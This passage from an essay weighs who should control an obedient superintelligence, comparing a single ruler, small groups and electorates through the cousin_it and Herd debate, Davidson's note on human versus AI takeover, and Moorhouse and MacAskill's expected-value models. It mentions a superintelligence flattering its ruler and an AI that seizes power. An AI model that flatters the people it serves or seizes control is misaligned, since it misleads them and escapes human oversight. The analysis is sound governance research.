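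The pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who debated Herd in writing, gave a much darker forecast. King Leopold II was good to Belgians, but in the Congo, where he had much more power, his agents treated people horribly. Rulers who don't need people's labour may still treat them badly, as the early United States did when it took Native Americans' land. A ruler who could create new beings might prefer them to us. Rulers also tend to want advisers who agree with them, and a flattering superintelligence would let a ruler lose touch with reality. If several such rulers compete, those who spend least on ordinary people will have the most left to compete with.

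Herd replies to the land examples that greed caused those crimes, and that a ruler with whole galaxies to use would have no reason to be greedy. That is a fair reply about land, but ideology doesn't weaken when resources are plentiful. A ruler who wants everyone to follow one religion gains a more effective means of enforcing it.

Herd's claim that time will improve the ruler is also weaker than it looks. A ruler might ask the AI for help in becoming wiser, but might instead ask for permanent flattery or for a change to their own mind that removes any wish to improve. Suppose the good kind of request and the bad kind each have a 1 per cent chance every year, and whichever comes first settles the outcome. After a few centuries the ruler will almost certainly have made one of them, and half of such rulers will have made the bad kind first. Time favours a good outcome only if the good kind of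 request is more likely.

Herd and cousin_it disagree less about collective control than this suggests. Both would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence, and the alternative cousin_it defends is individual possession, with many AIs in many hands. Herd concedes that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to gain full control. On his own estimates, the difference could be large. If each of five controllers independently has a 1 per cent chance of being truly horrible, the chance that a majority are horrible is about 0.001 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 0.9 per cent.

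Independence is doubtful here because of how people come to hold such power. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that anyone who seizes power with AI is likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). If 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and a malevolent person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, about 17 per cent of those who seize power are malevolent. Five conspirators would then have a malevolent majority 3.6 per cent of the time, even if their characters were independent. One citizen chosen by lot would have a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent, and so would be a safer ruler than these five voting together.

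Davidson also gives a reason that supports Herd. People with these traits often harm others as a means to an end, and someone who already rules the world has less need to. But he thinks sadism and revenge would remain as motives. His main, tentative conclusion is that rule by an AI that seized power might be less bad than rule by a human who did, but that scenario falls outside the assumption that the AI obeys.

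A ruler who isn't malevolent can still want something that others would find catastrophic. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* points out that people who agree about the present may want radically different futures once they have the power to get them. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With a superintelligence, the utilitarian might replace humanity with beings designed to feel as much pleasure as possible, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss.

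If this is right, the chance that a ruler picked at random wants something most others would hate could be far above 5 per cent. But it also makes majority rule more effective at preventing extreme futures, because people who want different extremes rarely form a majority. Suppose each of five controllers has a 50 per cent chance of wanting some extreme future, spread evenly over ten incompatible kinds. A single ruler would impose an extreme future half the time, but at least three of the five would want the same one only 1.2 per cent of the time. Otherwise they would have to compromise or leave things as they are.

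AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people might largely agree on good outcomes after enough reflection. Herd is optimistic because he similarly expects most people's reflection to end in roughly the same place, with a lot of freedom and concern for everyone's wellbeing. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. Forethought's own doubts about convergence count against that view and make it matter more who the ruler is.

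### When moderation is worth having

A group that blocks a tyrant's plans may also block the best plans anyone has. Suppose a single ruler has a 10 per cent chance of producing a great future, a 10 per cent chance of producing a ruined one, and otherwise produces a decent one, while an electorate always produces a decent one. Give the great future a value of 1 and write D for the value of the decent future and R for that of the ruined one. The electorate does better on average when

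D > 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × D + 0.1 × R

which simplifies to D > (1 + R)/2. The decent future has to be worth more than the halfway point between the great future and the ruined one. If ruin means extinction, with a value of zero, and D is 0.8, the electorate averages 0.8 and the ruler 0.74. If D is 0.2, the electorate averages 0.2 and the ruler 0.26.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a decent future is probably far less valuable than a great one, though most people would probably rate the two as close. A decent future might have a hundred billion happy and free people living at any one time, mostly on Earth, with no war and little suffering. If value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people use well, this future is worth almost nothing compared with one that uses the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A future that looks wonderful to everyone living in it could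 also fail badly in one respect, such as by mistreating digital minds.

They illustrate the second point with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Now suppose each factor depends on a decision, and a random ruler's decisions produce these random numbers, while a large group's decisions produce the average for every factor. Under the group, each factor is 0.5 and the future is always worth about 0.03. That is the same average value as under the ruler, but without the rare excellent futures or the many nearly worthless ones.

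Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of the happy but small future, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The table gives each option's expected value on three of the moral views they consider, with the best feasible future worth 1 and extinction 0.

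| Moral view | Value of the happy but small future | Value of dystopia | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit to good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good and bad both have a limit | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Only good has a limit | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The bold option is twelve times as good on the first view and disastrous on the third. Someone unsure which view is right needs a way to compare values across them. Moorhouse and MacAskill test three methods, of which one strongly favours the cautious option, one slightly favours it and one favours the bold option. They tentatively conclude that the first view should carry the most weight when people choose between options that are all better than extinction. But a real ruler is unlikely to offer a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, so the table is better evidence about how values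 affect the choice than about which form of control to prefer.

The case for moderation is stronger if the bad outcomes are worse than extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. At a weight of 4, a dystopia with as much bad in it as the best future has good is worth −4. In the example of the ruler and the electorate, the electorate then does better even if a decent future is worth only 0.0001, as long as more than about a quarter of the ruined futures are dystopias and the rest are extinctions. At a weight of 10, the threshold is about a tenth. So even for someone who cares mainly about filling the galaxies with good lives, moderation can be the better bet if tyrants who spread suffering aren't much rarer than visionaries.

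If the main danger is extinction, people who think the future will probably fall far short of its potential should give up less for safety. MacAskill illustrates his case with an 80 per cent chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century and, if it does, an expected value of 10 per cent of the best feasible future. The overall expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. On these figures, a form of control that removed all risk of catastrophe but lowered the expected value of the surviving futures from 10 to 7 per cent would do more harm than good, because the overall expected value would fall to 0.07.

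Moderation does the most damage when it is permanent. MacAskill's goal is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can still steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. An electorate could vote to leave distant galaxies unclaimed for a century while people work out what to do with them. The delay would lose little of their value, though somebody would have to stop others from claiming them in the meantime. But if the electorate voted to split the galaxies for ever between the plans that were popular that year, none would be left for better ideas that came later.
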